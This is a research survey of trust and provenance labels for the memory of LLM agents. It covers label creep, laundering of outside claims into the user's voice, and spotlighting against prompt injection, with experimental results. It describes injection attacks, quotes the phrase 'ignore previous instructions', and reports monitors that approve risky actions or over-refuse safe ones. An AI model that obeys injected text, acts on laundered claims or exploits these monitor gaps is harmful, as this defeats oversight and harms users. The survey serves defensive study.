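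The "web of trust" used by PGP, an encryption system, is closer to endorsement. Users sign one another's cryptographic keys to confirm that a particular key belongs to a particular person. A signature covers one exact key, as a hash covers one exact document, and isn't an endorsement of anything the key's owner later writes. An ordinary link is much vaguer. Van Stegeren calls it only a weak proxy for trust, since people link to pages for many reasons.

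### Almost everything ends up untrusted

A serious drawback of this rule is that it can mark most answers as untrusted even when most passages are trusted. If one passage in ten is untrusted, independently of the others, an answer that draws on ten passages has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of using at least one untrusted passage. With twenty passages, the chance is 88%. The problem gets worse when an agent saves and reuses its answers, because the labels can only go down. Security researchers call this label creep.

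In 1977, MITRE called the low-water mark "rather disagreeable" in practice, because a program could lose the right to change files it needed and could recover only by starting again.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in groups of 5 to 20 agents. Their labels mark sensitive data instead of untrusted data, but spread the same way. Most experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, which stayed on every agent that handled the data. They measured the loss as the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

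Layout made some difference. When all messages passed through a central agent and 4 of the 20 calls were sensitive, about 5 percentage points more of the calls carried the label than under an ideal layout, which had a direct link wherever a task needed one. Direct links between agents reduced the loss, as did concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents. Adding agents also helped, but in the best-connected layouts the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Some loss remained even under the ideal layout. Gregory and colleagues ran no language models, and their agents never forgot a label, so the percentages may not carry over to real systems, but the ideal case still shows that some of the spread comes from the tasks themselves.

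An organisation could instead let its assistant read only trusted sources, but a curated collection can't cover every question (*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, 2026).

### True corrections from weak sources

Weak sources are sometimes right, and a system that discounts them will then be wrong. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, measured this with a memory called Nous. For each fact, such as which database a project uses, Nous stores a probability for every candidate value. Each new report shifts the probabilities according to its reliability *r*, where

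*r* = min(provenance, content)

The provenance score depends on the channel the report came through, and the content score depends on how confident its wording sounds. Taking the minimum of the two matters because an attacker can choose the wording. False reports in an authoritative style got an average content score of 0.96, against 0.25 for hedged ones, but confident wording can't lift a report above the cap for its channel.

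In a simulated attack, four trusted reports established a true value, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false reports through a channel capped at 0.2. A memory that kept the latest value switched to the false one after a single report. A memory that used the majority value still had the true one after three false reports, but not after ten. Nous never accepted the false value in 400 trials at each setting. Its protection worked against any number of reports on channels capped at 0.5 or below, but failed above about 0.55.

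The update rule explains the threshold. With two candidate values, a report multiplies the odds of the value it supports by *r*/(1 − *r*). When *r* is 0.5, the factor is 1 and the report has no effect. At 0.55 it is 1.22, so enough reports will make the value they support the more likely one. At 0.2 it is 0.25, so each report makes the value it supports less likely.

That helps when the report is false. But when Singh sent true corrections through a channel capped at 0.3, average accuracy on tests with contradictory reports fell from 100% to 54%. With the cap, accuracy was 88% where conflicts were sparse and 21% where there were many false statements. At a cap of 0.3 the factor is 0.43, so with two candidate values each true correction would make the value it reports less likely, which probably explains part of the fall. A memory that gave such reports no weight would resist a flood of false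 ones equally well and do less damage to true corrections, though it would still ignore them.

The tests used synthetic data, and Singh assigned the channel scores by hand. The protection also disappeared when false reports passed through a trusted tool and received the tool's higher score. Still, the trade-off doesn't depend on these details, because a true correction and a false one can arrive on the same channel in the same wording.

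### Dropping what the answer did not need

One way to reduce over-labelling is to find out whether the untrusted text mattered. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, start by letting the model answer a question *x* from all the retrieved documents *C*. The software then measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer *y* from the trusted documents *C*ₜ alone. It accepts the smaller set if

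*U*(*y* | *x*, *C*) − *U*(*y* | *x*, *C*ₜ) ≤ *λ*

where *U* is higher when the model finds the answer less surprising and *λ* is the loss that the operator will tolerate.

The software runs the model again with only the trusted documents and returns the new answer, instead of putting a better label on the first one. Untrusted text therefore can't have contributed a word to it, even if the influence test was wrong or an attacker fooled the test. The lowest-trust rule still applies, but to fewer inputs.

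In 40 invented conversations with a tool-using assistant, 20 answers had an untrusted label they didn't need. The method corrected 17 of these with a small Llama 2 model and 19 with a large one. On questions about news articles, it corrected only 57% of 647 avoidable labels with the small model. In about 23% of the cases where it chose the better label, the answer had needed the untrusted article, so the second answer was safe but possibly worse.

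An attacker still has some influence over which answer is returned, because the test that chooses it uses the untrusted documents. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that someone could add distracting text to stop the label from improving. The method also takes extra model runs, usually only a few when there are two trust levels.

The assistant can't answer from trusted documents alone if the information appears only in an untrusted one, such as an email giving the printer's new account number. Once a staff member confirms the number on the wiki, the assistant can answer from the wiki alone. Siddiqui and colleagues describe this as a natural form of endorsement, in which a trusted source repeats an untrusted claim.

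### Weighing the ancestors of a memory

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, try to reduce over-labelling in an agent's long-term memory. Their system keeps a graph that links each memory *c* to its parents, the texts that were in the prompt when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the memory. Only parents whose weight exceeds a threshold *τ* count:

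*trust*(*c*) = max of *trust*(*p*) over parents *p* with *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*

Their numbers run from 0 for trusted text to 3 for external text, so their maximum corresponds to the minimum in the formulas above. Suppose a memory draws on the wiki with a weight of 0.9 and on a forum post with a weight of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.3, the memory stays trusted, whereas the plain rule would mark it untrusted.

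Ouyang and Hou prove, by much the same induction as before, that an untrusted label persists along any chain in which every weight exceeds the threshold. In one test the weights started at 0.9 and shrank by 30% with each rewriting, reaching 0.31 at the fourth step and 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label disappears at the fifth step. A memory with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted by default, so an attacker gains by making a hostile source look unimportant. When the hostile source had a weight of 0.2, the system allowed the forbidden action.

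A stricter setting counts every parent with any weight, which makes it equivalent to the lowest-trust rule. Another setting blocks sensitive actions based on memories that have no recorded parents. This closed one loophole but also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had saved directly.

The system's main results support keeping a record of ancestry. In a scripted test, the system stopped all three kinds of attack, while a defence that checked only who had signed each memory stopped just one. These results don't show that weighting works, because every weight was set to 1. The shrinking weights also came from a script instead of a model that judged influence.

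A different feature, checking the source of each detail separately, such as the recipient or the amount, did more to preserve useful work. In 13 test actions, trusted and untrusted text appeared in the same prompt. Blocking an action whenever any untrusted text was present stopped all 13. Checking each detail let 9 go ahead and still blocked every value the attacker supplied. For example, the assistant could make a payment using details from a trusted bill even though a stranger's note was also in the prompt. Ouyang and Hou call these checks authority rules, though they concern permission to act.

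### Endorsement by a person

When the only source for a fact is untrusted, somebody has to decide whether to rely on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement as a controlled exception that lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. The clerk might call the printer, hear the same account number and approve it. The company can then trust that number for paying that printer. The rest of the email stays untrusted, including any request to pay early.

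Untrusted text must not steer the decision to endorse a value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) sets out a formal language for describing agents, in which a value remains untrusted if the program reaches the endorsing step only because untrusted data led it there. A clerk who rings the phone number in the email is letting untrusted text steer the check, and the attacker will answer and confirm the account. The number has to come from the company's own records.

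Endorsement also takes time, and a clerk who has to approve dozens of items a day may stop reading them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work on agents that consider trust labels when planning, so that they need fewer approvals.

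## Do labels survive when text is summarised, merged or passed on?

The lowest-trust rule works only if software records which sources went into a text and carries their labels forward. That is easy when a program copies a file. But a model that summarises an email or merges two notes writes new text, which may leave out where its contents came from. Laundering happens when this kind of rewriting removes the sign of a low-trust origin, so that the text later looks like a trusted statement. An attacker can cause this deliberately, but it also happens in ordinary use.

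### From an email to the user's wish

Suppose the clerk has told the assistant to pay the printer on the first of each month. An outside email then says that the printer's account number is now 4471. The table shows what happens to that number in the assistant's memory when its label is in the text, which the model can rewrite, and when its label is in a separate field, which only the software can change.

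| Step | Text in the store | Label in the text | Label in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The email arrives | "Our account has changed to 4471." | Outside email, unconfirmed | Untrusted |
| 2. The agent writes a note | "The printer's account is 4471." | Gone | Untrusted, copied from the email |
| 3. Consolidation merges the note with the clerk's instruction | "The user wants the printer paid on the 1st, to account 4471." | Gone, and the text now credits the user | Untrusted, by the lowest-trust rule |
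| 4. A later session retrieves the merged note | The same | Gone, so the note reads as the clerk's wish | Untrusted, so code can hold the payment |

The text loses its origin at step 2, where the agent leaves out the email, and step 3 adds a false origin. A more careful agent could have written "according to an unconfirmed email", but that phrase would have to survive the merge and every later rewrite. The field survives because the model never rewrites it.

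The field has to record where the content came from, though. If the software records only who wrote each memory, the field also loses the origin at step 2, because the agent wrote the note. Ouyang and Hou describe the same gap in cryptographic signatures. The agent's signature on its own note is valid, so checking it can't distinguish a laundered claim from a harmless summary.

### What rewriting removes

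Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that use a language model to turn conversations into short stored facts. Kwon gave both products five wordings of a casual remark that a user had mentioned the promotion of Alice, a fictional employee, to administrator. Both products stored a plain fact about Alice's clearance every time, while a control that saved each message word for word always kept the tentative phrasing. The choice of model made little difference, as each of the four models Kwon tried with mem0 turned at least four of the five remarks into plain facts.

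A third product, Zep, did somewhat better. In tests on twelve subjects, it never restated a "probably" as fact, but it left out the speaker in all twelve cases and restated rumour as fact in eleven.

Chains of agents lose the same kind of information. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave models claims that an action was authorised, each tagged as unverified, and asked them to summarise the claims or compress them for memory. Two stronger models graded the results without knowing which model had written them. Summarisers lost the unverified status outright in 10–13% of 60 outputs. Five memory compressors, with 50 notes each, lost it in 36–90% of notes. Compressing for memory therefore looks riskier than summarising, at least with these models, which had at most 14 billion parameters.

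### Which lost words matter

A missing caveat does harm only if it would have changed what a later agent did. Kwon tested this with an access-control agent that could grant a request, deny it or pass it to a human. In the test, Alice was allowed only to view files, but the agent's memory described her as an administrator.

When the memory stated this flatly, each of the five models tested granted 81% of requests, a figure fixed by the mix of requests. Attributing the statement to a user made a large difference only on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the rate fell to 47%. Adding a forged reference to a "system of record" left the rate at 81% on every model. Hedging the claim with "probably" cut the rate to zero on the two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% on the other three, but "reportedly" did not lower the rate on four of the five models.

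Provenance labels written in words usually name the speaker, but these models responded mainly to expressions of doubt. Hu found something similar with Qwen2.5-14B, which approved 16% of risky actions when the claim was marked "unverified" and 87% when it was marked only "requester-reported".

Hu's main test was of monitors, models that approve or refuse another agent's proposals. It used 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, that would be fine if somebody had really authorised them. With the unverified tag, the average probability of approval was 5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 9% for Qwen2.5-14B. Removing both the tag and the name of the agent making the claim raised it to 60% and 98%. Hu then sent tagged claims through a summariser and a memory compressor before three monitors saw them. Approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%.

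While the tag was visible, those three monitors also refused 47–100% of safe requests, but they refused none once it had disappeared along the chain. The tag seems to have made them more likely to refuse requests in general, rather than better at distinguishing risky ones from safe ones. Other monitors ignored it, and Mistral-7B approved every risky action even when the tag was visible.

A more faithful summariser kept the wording about verification in 98% of cases, up from 59%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. In some summaries, the claim of authorisation became the main statement and "Verification not available" came at the end. The actions in Hu's study were hand-written and most of the monitors were small, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. The main comparison also removed the tag and the speaker together, so it can't show how much each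 contributed.

### An attacker's page in the user's voice

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied laundering as an attack. Each test had two tasks. In the first, an agent read something the attacker controlled, such as a web page, and a model wrote a memory of it. In the second, the agent retrieved that memory and could take a high-risk action the user hadn't requested. In one example, a page recommends resuming "workflow PM-A011" for future monitor setup, and the memory presents this as the user's own workflow. A filter that searched for typical injection phrases had no effect on memories like these, because the rewriting had removed the phrases.

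Six open-weight models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, presented the attacker's content as the user's history, workflow or confirmation in 87–100% of synthetic cases. They did the same in 96–100% of cases adapted from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents with tools, although the forbidden action followed in only 5–49%. Even when few attacks succeed, memory can therefore be full of notes that wrongly attribute the attacker's content to the user, and any of these notes might affect a later task.

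Xu and colleagues also told the model that wrote the memories to keep readable cues about the source in the text. On the synthetic cases, with no other defence, the attack success rate rose from 87% without the cues to 97% with them when Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories, and stayed at 100% when Llama3-8B did. The memories with cues may also have described the page more fully, including the details an agent needs to carry out the attack.

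Filtering by provenance before any action stopped every attack when the memories had kept their cues, but none when the summariser had already dropped those cues.

These results come from 30 malicious synthetic cases per model. The writers were small models, so the tests are weak evidence of how today's strongest models would treat the same cues.

### Laundering with no attacker

Kwon's study also covers laundering that nobody planted. In some conversations, someone correctly says that Alice is an administrator, but she later loses the role. When the same conversation included the correction, both mem0 and LangMem recorded it, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened somewhere the products had no access to, they kept the old remark as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Kwon invented these conversations,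 so they can't show how often this happens in real use.

In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Ward (2026) describes reading an agent's reasoning during his daily work and seeing it attribute to him a decision he had never made, which was the opposite of what he wanted. An earlier agent had apparently written the decision into a shared document store. Ward recalls this happening several times, and argues that a human's name on a decision discourages later agents from questioning it. This is one person's recollection, and Ward noticed the error only because he happened to be reading along.

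Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, measured the harm in a controlled setting. Like Xu and colleagues, they use "authority" to mean permission to act. One model, the writer, kept a record of who was allowed to do what as an organisation's messages arrived. A second model, the executor, saw only that record and a new request. A hidden ledger held the correct permissions. The tests covered purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, with seven writers and two executors.

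In one case, a manager let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier for up to $6,000, but later limited the permission to lunches. A routine entry in the company's purchasing system then listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer treated that entry as a change to the permission, and the executor would then place a $6,000 order for refreshments.

When writers updated structured records as messages arrived, they created false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. With such a permission in memory, the executor carried out the unauthorised action in 99.0% of replays. When Cerruti and colleagues swapped in a correct memory and changed nothing else, only 1 of 390 replays ended in an unauthorised action. That rate is low partly because they had chosen executors that made no mistakes when given a correct memory, but the comparison still shows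 that the false record caused the actions.

The damage came mostly from repeated rewriting. Unauthorised actions followed in 0.8% of cases on average when writers read the whole history at once, and in 27.7% when they updated the same kind of record step by step. In a separate purchasing test, memories contained false permissions for 0.5% of unauthorised requests when nobody mentioned an old permission again, and 17.5% when two later messages restated it.

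The agent's own records also caused errors. When Cerruti and colleagues added the executor's log to the messages, writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's log lines. A control with the same number of neutral notices produced four such records. This is close to what Ward describes, although in the experiment these records reduced legitimate work more than they increased unauthorised actions.

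The cases were synthetic, with 8 to 16 in each field, and another language model helped draft them, so the experiment can't show how common such errors are in real companies. It also didn't include an attacker, who could presumably place misleading restatements where they would do the most damage.

### Labelling at the moment of writing

Software has to attach the label when it saves the note. Xu and colleagues keep each memory's source, trust level and history of changes in fields that the model writing the memory can't edit. They apply the lowest-trust rule to each claim in a memory separately, so only the observations that support a claim affect its level. In the merged note about the printer, the payment date stays usable because it came from the clerk, while the account number stays untrusted because it came from the email. If the software can't tell which memory supports a detail of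 the proposed action, it uses the lowest level among all the candidates. Only a recorded endorsement can raise the level, and it must match the user, the target and the kind of action.

Such fields are only as reliable as the code that fills them in. When Xu and colleagues deleted the source field from 20% of memories, no attack succeeded, but the share of confirmed, legitimate actions that succeeded fell from 100% to 81%. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

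A correct source label also doesn't guarantee a correct record. Cerruti and colleagues tried discarding every permission record that cited anyone without the power to grant permissions. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague without that power. Some false permissions remained because the record cited the right manager but misstated what the manager had allowed.

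How memories are worded still matters. When Kwon told the model that wrote them to preserve any doubt in the original, wrongly granted requests fell from 45% to 10%, and confident statements from reliable sources stayed usable. This helps with honest hearsay, but not with an attacker who writes a confident lie.

### Keeping trust levels apart

Keeping outside claims and the clerk's instructions in separate stores, and consolidating only within each store, prevents the merge at step 3. Every merge then has inputs of a single trust level, so the clerk's instruction never acquires an outsider's account number or label. However, contradictions between the stores remain until somebody resolves them. The separation also has to continue after retrieval, so if the agent reads from both stores and writes a new note, that note belongs in the less trusted store.

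Keeping the original messages helps too. Cerruti and colleagues had writers rebuild their records from the full history after every third block of messages, which cut unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% on average. Rebuilding required up to three times as much input, and the benefit could fade quickly. In one small test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, but 48.1% when two more updates followed the rebuild.

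Notes within one store can still share an origin without appearing to. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studied this in software that uses language models to analyse suspicious programs. Text planted in a program can turn up in the output of several analysis tools and look like independent evidence. A checker that counted each record separately accepted 23 of 40 false claims. When it grouped records by origin, using a table kept outside the model, it accepted none of the false claims and still accepted all 40 true ones. In the printer's case, the email and two notes about it would count as one source. The test programs were synthetic, and grouping can't detect an attacker who sends the same claim from two unconnected accounts.

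### Withdrawing a bad source

If the clerk learns that the email was a fraud and deletes it, the agent's note and the merged note remain. Finding them requires a record of which earlier texts each memory came from, known as lineage. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems after a source had become invalid and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected memories remained available to the agent. The paper's own method withdraws everything derived from the bad source before trying to repair anything, which reduces the figure to 0%. This result follows from the design and holds only if the lineage is complete.

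Whether a provenance record is complete depends on what counts as a parent. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) count everything the model saw when it wrote a memory. Their purpose is privacy, but the record-keeping is the same as for provenance labels. They planted 71 secrets in long conversations and had a model with 7 billion parameters write the memories. When they erased only the original messages, 67 secrets were still recoverable from what the model had written. When they also erased every memory descended from those messages, none were recoverable. When they recorded only the three most similar texts as parents, the memories left after erasure still revealed what 13 of the secrets were about.

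The full rule removes a lot of innocent material. If somebody withdraws a random share *p* of the source messages, a memory with *f* messages behind it survives with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)^*f*

For *p* = 1%, a memory that draws on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one that draws on 180 has a 16% chance. In the experiment, memories written from whole sessions drew on about 180 messages on average, though the number varied widely. Withdrawing 1% of messages erased 73.0% of these memories, compared with 3.8% of memories written from only four messages. Smaller models also answered questions better from the four-message memories. The system can restore much of the loss by having the model rewrite the affected memories from the remaining sources. After it did so for the session-based memories, answers were as good as before the withdrawal.

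A withdrawal mark has no effect unless the retrieval software checks it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with an old company policy and its replacement. None enforced the withdrawal in every case. Some never recorded it, some did not pass it to the application, and some returned the old policy anyway. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the old one higher in every scenario, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The experiment had no attacker. The old policy was the company's own text, so a provenance label would correctly have marked it as trusted.

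Repairing a system's memory can't undo every consequence. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that revokes beliefs based on a withdrawn record and sets aside summaries until it can rebuild them. It tries to compensate for reversible actions but can only log the others. It fixes in advance which tools count as reversible, so it can't account for an action that later becomes final, such as a refund once it settles.

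## Does a visible label stop a model acting on hostile text?

Software can use a surviving label to block an action, or it can show the label to the model and leave the decision to the model. Showing the label is simpler because nobody has to write rules for every kind of action. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this works well on most current models when the label is explicit and correct. It has little effect on a few models, and vaguer labels are much less effective on almost any model.

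### Spotlighting in 2024

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a paper from Microsoft, tested three ways of marking untrusted text, which it called "spotlighting". Delimiting puts markers around the text. Datamarking puts them between the words, so "our bank has changed" becomes "our^bank^has^changed". Encoding rewrites the whole document in a notation such as base64, which looks like gibberish to a person but which a capable model can read directly. In each case, the instructions also told the model not to obey anything inside the document.

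The researchers generated 1,000 documents, each containing an order to forget earlier instructions and reply with one keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the reply completely, so a reply that summarised the document and also mentioned the keyword counted as safe.

When OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised these documents without any defence, about 60% of attacks succeeded. A written warning barely changed that figure, but a warning with delimiters halved it. In a separate comparison, datamarking cut the rate from about 50% to 3.1%. Encoding cut it to zero for summaries and 1.8% for questions about a document. Datamarking did not measurably lower scores on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4, a stronger model, could still do most of them.

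The paper recommended datamarking for general use and encoding for the strongest models. It advised against delimiters, which an attacker can forge. Some encodings, such as ROT13 but not Base64, have a similar weakness. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker could send an instruction written in ROT13, and the system's encoding step would turn it back into plain English.

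It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from telling the model where the text was from. The paper acknowledged that it had no clear explanation of why spotlighting helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* later found that Google's own version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack text. A marker every eight characters splits a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" into pieces that the model is less likely to treat as an order. If this is the main effect, spotlighting would probably do little against a false account number, which contains no such phrase and must stay readable to the model.

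### Later tests of spotlighting

Several later studies tested delimiters, the version that the original paper advised against, and their results vary a lot. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks, using three models. Without a defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacks. A safety instruction cut this to 25.6% and delimiters to 18.3%. Delimiters also raised useful actions from 17% to 78%, presumably because fewer attacks diverted the agents from their work.

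*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) found much less benefit on AgentDojo, the test suite for agents with tools. With delimiters, the attack success rate fell from 1.8% to 0.2% on Llama 3.3 70B, stayed at 7.2% on DeepSeek-V3, and rose from 10.0% to 13.3% on GPT-4o-mini. That rise is about 17 more successful attacks in 512 runs, which could be chance. No attack succeeded on GPT-5-mini with or without delimiters, so it had no room to improve, but Rassul and Rashid count it among the three of four models that saw no benefit or got worse.

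In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work by typing commands on a computer, by hiding attacks in files, program output and other material the agents read. To compare defences, they chose 20 attacks and the tasks on which agents were most vulnerable. Without a defence, the average attack success rate on five models was 58.2%. Markers that named the type of each piece of text, such as file content, cut the rate to 25.7%. Explicit instructions to resist injection cut it to 14.3%.

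In 2024, instructions alone barely affected GPT-3.5-Turbo, so newer models may follow them better. Both defences also affected task completion, by amounts that varied between models. The markers reduced it by 18.3 percentage points on Gemma-3-12B but only 3.6 on GPT-4o-mini. The instructions reduced it by 16.9 points on Gemma-3-12B and raised it by 42.4 on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. A language model scored these runs, and in a check that deliberately included many disputed cases, it missed 24 of 60 attacks that people had judged successful. The true attack success rates may therefore be higher.

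Scoring errors can also overstate how often attacks succeed. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same recorded runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when an attack counted as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's chosen tool, but 1.2% when the scoring checked what the agent had asked the tool to do. After the paper corrected this and three other faults, one model's reported rate fell from 62.8% to zero. A difference of a few percentage points between two studies of spotlighting therefore means very little.

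All of these tests used attacks written in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that such attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting, but that the defence failed once attackers adapted to it.

### The same claim from different speakers

*When Memory Becomes Authority* tested whether a model acts differently when only the speaker changes. The researchers took 50 customer-service conversations from airlines, shops and telecoms companies, and added a claim to each in seven situations, giving 350 matched pairs.

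In one pair, a customer asks about an airline's cancellation policy. In the permitted version, the customer also says that their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the forbidden version, that claim appears instead in a third-party report included in the policy lookup result. The rest of the conversation is identical. Later, the customer makes a request that depends on their home city without naming it. The agent should use Asterhaven if the customer supplied it, and otherwise should ask or refuse.

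Other pairs involve a procedure an outside source recommends, or a suggestion from the assistant that the customer never accepted. The benchmark tests permission to act, so many of the claims could be true. It counts an attack as successful whenever the model acts on a claim the customer never made or approved.

In the first stage, seven models summarised the conversations as memories under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored some outside claims as though they were the user's own facts, wishes or rules. The exception, GPT-5.5 with one of the product prompts, stored none of the 350 outside claims at all.

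On average, the models discarded 74.0% of outside claims, stored 8.2% with their source and stored 17.8% without it, so about two-thirds of the claims they kept had no source. When the researchers marked each claim as something the model had to store, the share stored without a source rose to 55.8%. An instruction to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty reduced that share to 9.9%, and the models still kept nearly as many claims. With that instruction, GPT-5.4 mini still stored 29.7% of claims without a source, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stored 0.6% without one.

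### With and without a correct label

In the second stage, the researchers supplied the memory themselves so that poor summarising couldn't affect the result. Each of the seven models received a memory and a request, and could call a tool, ask a question or refuse.

When the software showed a label, it used one of three words and explained what each allowed. "Authorized" meant that the user had stated or approved the claim. "Attested" meant that the assistant had made the claim, so it couldn't establish what the user wanted. "Unendorsed" meant that the claim couldn't decide a protected detail of an action until the user confirmed it. The table gives averages for the seven models, with 2,450 permitted and 2,450 forbidden cases in each row.

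| What the model saw | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions completed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% | −0.9 |
| The claim with its source named in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% | 13.1 |
| The bare claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% | −0.1 |
| The bare claim, with the lowest label on everything | 5.1% | 5.1% | 0.0 |
| The bare claim and its correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% | 48.1 |
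| The claim with its source named, and its correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% | 51.2 |

The last column is the best guide to whether a model could tell the two cases apart, because a model that always acts and one that never acts both score zero.

In the first row, a difference close to zero was inevitable. The bare memory reads "The user's home city is Asterhaven" in both versions, and the later request is the same too. If *x* is the prompt, then

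P(act | *x*, the user said it) = P(act | *x*, somebody else said it)

because the model sees only *x*. No model, however careful, could have done better than chance. The figure of 50.3% therefore shows how often these models act on an ordinary-looking memory. It doesn't show that they weighed the source and got it wrong half the time.

The general warning failed for the same reason. Every memory carried the same warning that it might be distorted or unreliable, whether the claim came from the customer or a stranger, so the models could not use it to separate permitted cases from forbidden ones. A model could respond only by acting less often on everything. The warning had a strong effect on GLM-5.2, which acted on about 3% of memories of either kind, and little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which acted on about 45%.

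The "lowest label" baseline applied the lowest-trust rule to an entire conversation instead of to the sources of each memory, so every memory got the least permissive label of any source in the conversation. Since each conversation included tool output, even the customer's own statements were labelled "Unendorsed". Six of the seven models followed the label and took almost no actions, whether permitted or forbidden. GPT-5.4 mini took 121 of the 125 forbidden actions under this baseline.

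The models still took 40.5% of the forbidden actions when the sentence itself clearly named the source, as in "A third-party report says that the user's home city is Asterhaven." Such a sentence doesn't say what the agent may do with a claim from that source, whereas the labels came with a rule. The experiment had no condition in which the model saw the source and the rule without a label, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the label and how much from having a clear rule.

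With correct labels, GPT-5.4 mini took 116 of the 142 remaining forbidden actions. The other six models took 26 in 2,100 cases, or about 1.2%. GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 33.1% to 13.4% when the memory named its source as well as showing the label, so the wording of a memory can still reduce forbidden actions in a model that responds less to labels.

Labels worked least well on the assistant's own suggestions. Models acted on 11.7% of these even when shown both the source and the label, compared with at most 2.0% in any other situation. These memories carried the label "Attested", which may sound more like approval than intended.

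An action counted only if the model used the right tool with exactly the right details. This strict scoring partly explains why models completed only about half of the permitted actions. It also means that a forbidden action with one wrong detail didn't count against them.

### When the system has to work out the label

The labels in those tests were correct because the researchers supplied them. In the third stage, a system had to assign the labels itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote memories from each conversation, and Qwen3.7-Max then picked the message that best supported each memory. Ordinary code turned the role of that message's speaker into a label and stored it. Gemini later received the labelled memories and chose an action.

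Without labels, this system took 59 of the 350 forbidden actions. With the labels it had worked out, it took none, and completed permitted actions rose from 139 to 140. Qwen's labels matched another model's reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 memories. Qwen labelled 26 memories too permissively, but none of these led to a forbidden action.

Zero forbidden actions is an encouraging result, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose Gemini because it had responded well to correct labels in an earlier round, so the result is weak evidence of how a model like GPT-5.4 mini would behave. They had also used part of the data to choose the models. On the 70 pairs not used for that choice, forbidden actions fell from 10 to zero, and completed permitted actions stayed at 20. Because there were only 50 original conversations, the true rate of forbidden actions could be as high as 7%.

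Qwen had to read the outside text to decide where each memory came from, so a hostile passage could mislead it into attributing a claim to the user. The test didn't cover this risk. A system that records the source when it fetches a document doesn't depend on a model to judge where the text came from.

Labels also can't recover a claim that the model never saved to memory. Gemini stored only 256 of the 350 claims that users had made themselves, which limited the number of permitted actions regardless of the labels.

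### Sixty sessions in a back office

Motwani tested labels over a longer period in the simulated back office. Each run lasted 60 sessions and included 135 requests about twenty invented companies. The user stated 20 details early on, such as account numbers and billing contacts. Another 15 true details, such as a real supplier's new account number, arrived only in outside documents. The attacker's documents contained 30 planted items per run, or 150 per model over five runs.

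A third of the planted items were standing instructions to copy material to an outside address. Another third contradicted a detail the user had given, and the rest supplied a detail the user had never mentioned.

Each model worked under three conditions. With no defence, its notes did not record their source. In the labels condition, software marked the user's statements as trusted. It marked anything the model wrote after reading an outside document as untrusted and recorded the document's name. Untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions. The model could see the labels, but nothing stopped it acting on an untrusted note.

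The enforced condition kept the labels and added rules in ordinary code. The software never merged trusted notes with untrusted ones, and a value from the user outranked any other. An untrusted note couldn't start an action. Before the model could use an untrusted account number for a payment, the software showed the user the number and its source. Once the user approved it, the software treated the number as the user's own statement.

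| Model | Attack success, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Acted on untrusted notes when it had no others (labels shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 347 of 349 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 145 of 214 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 19 of 196 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 275 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 197 |
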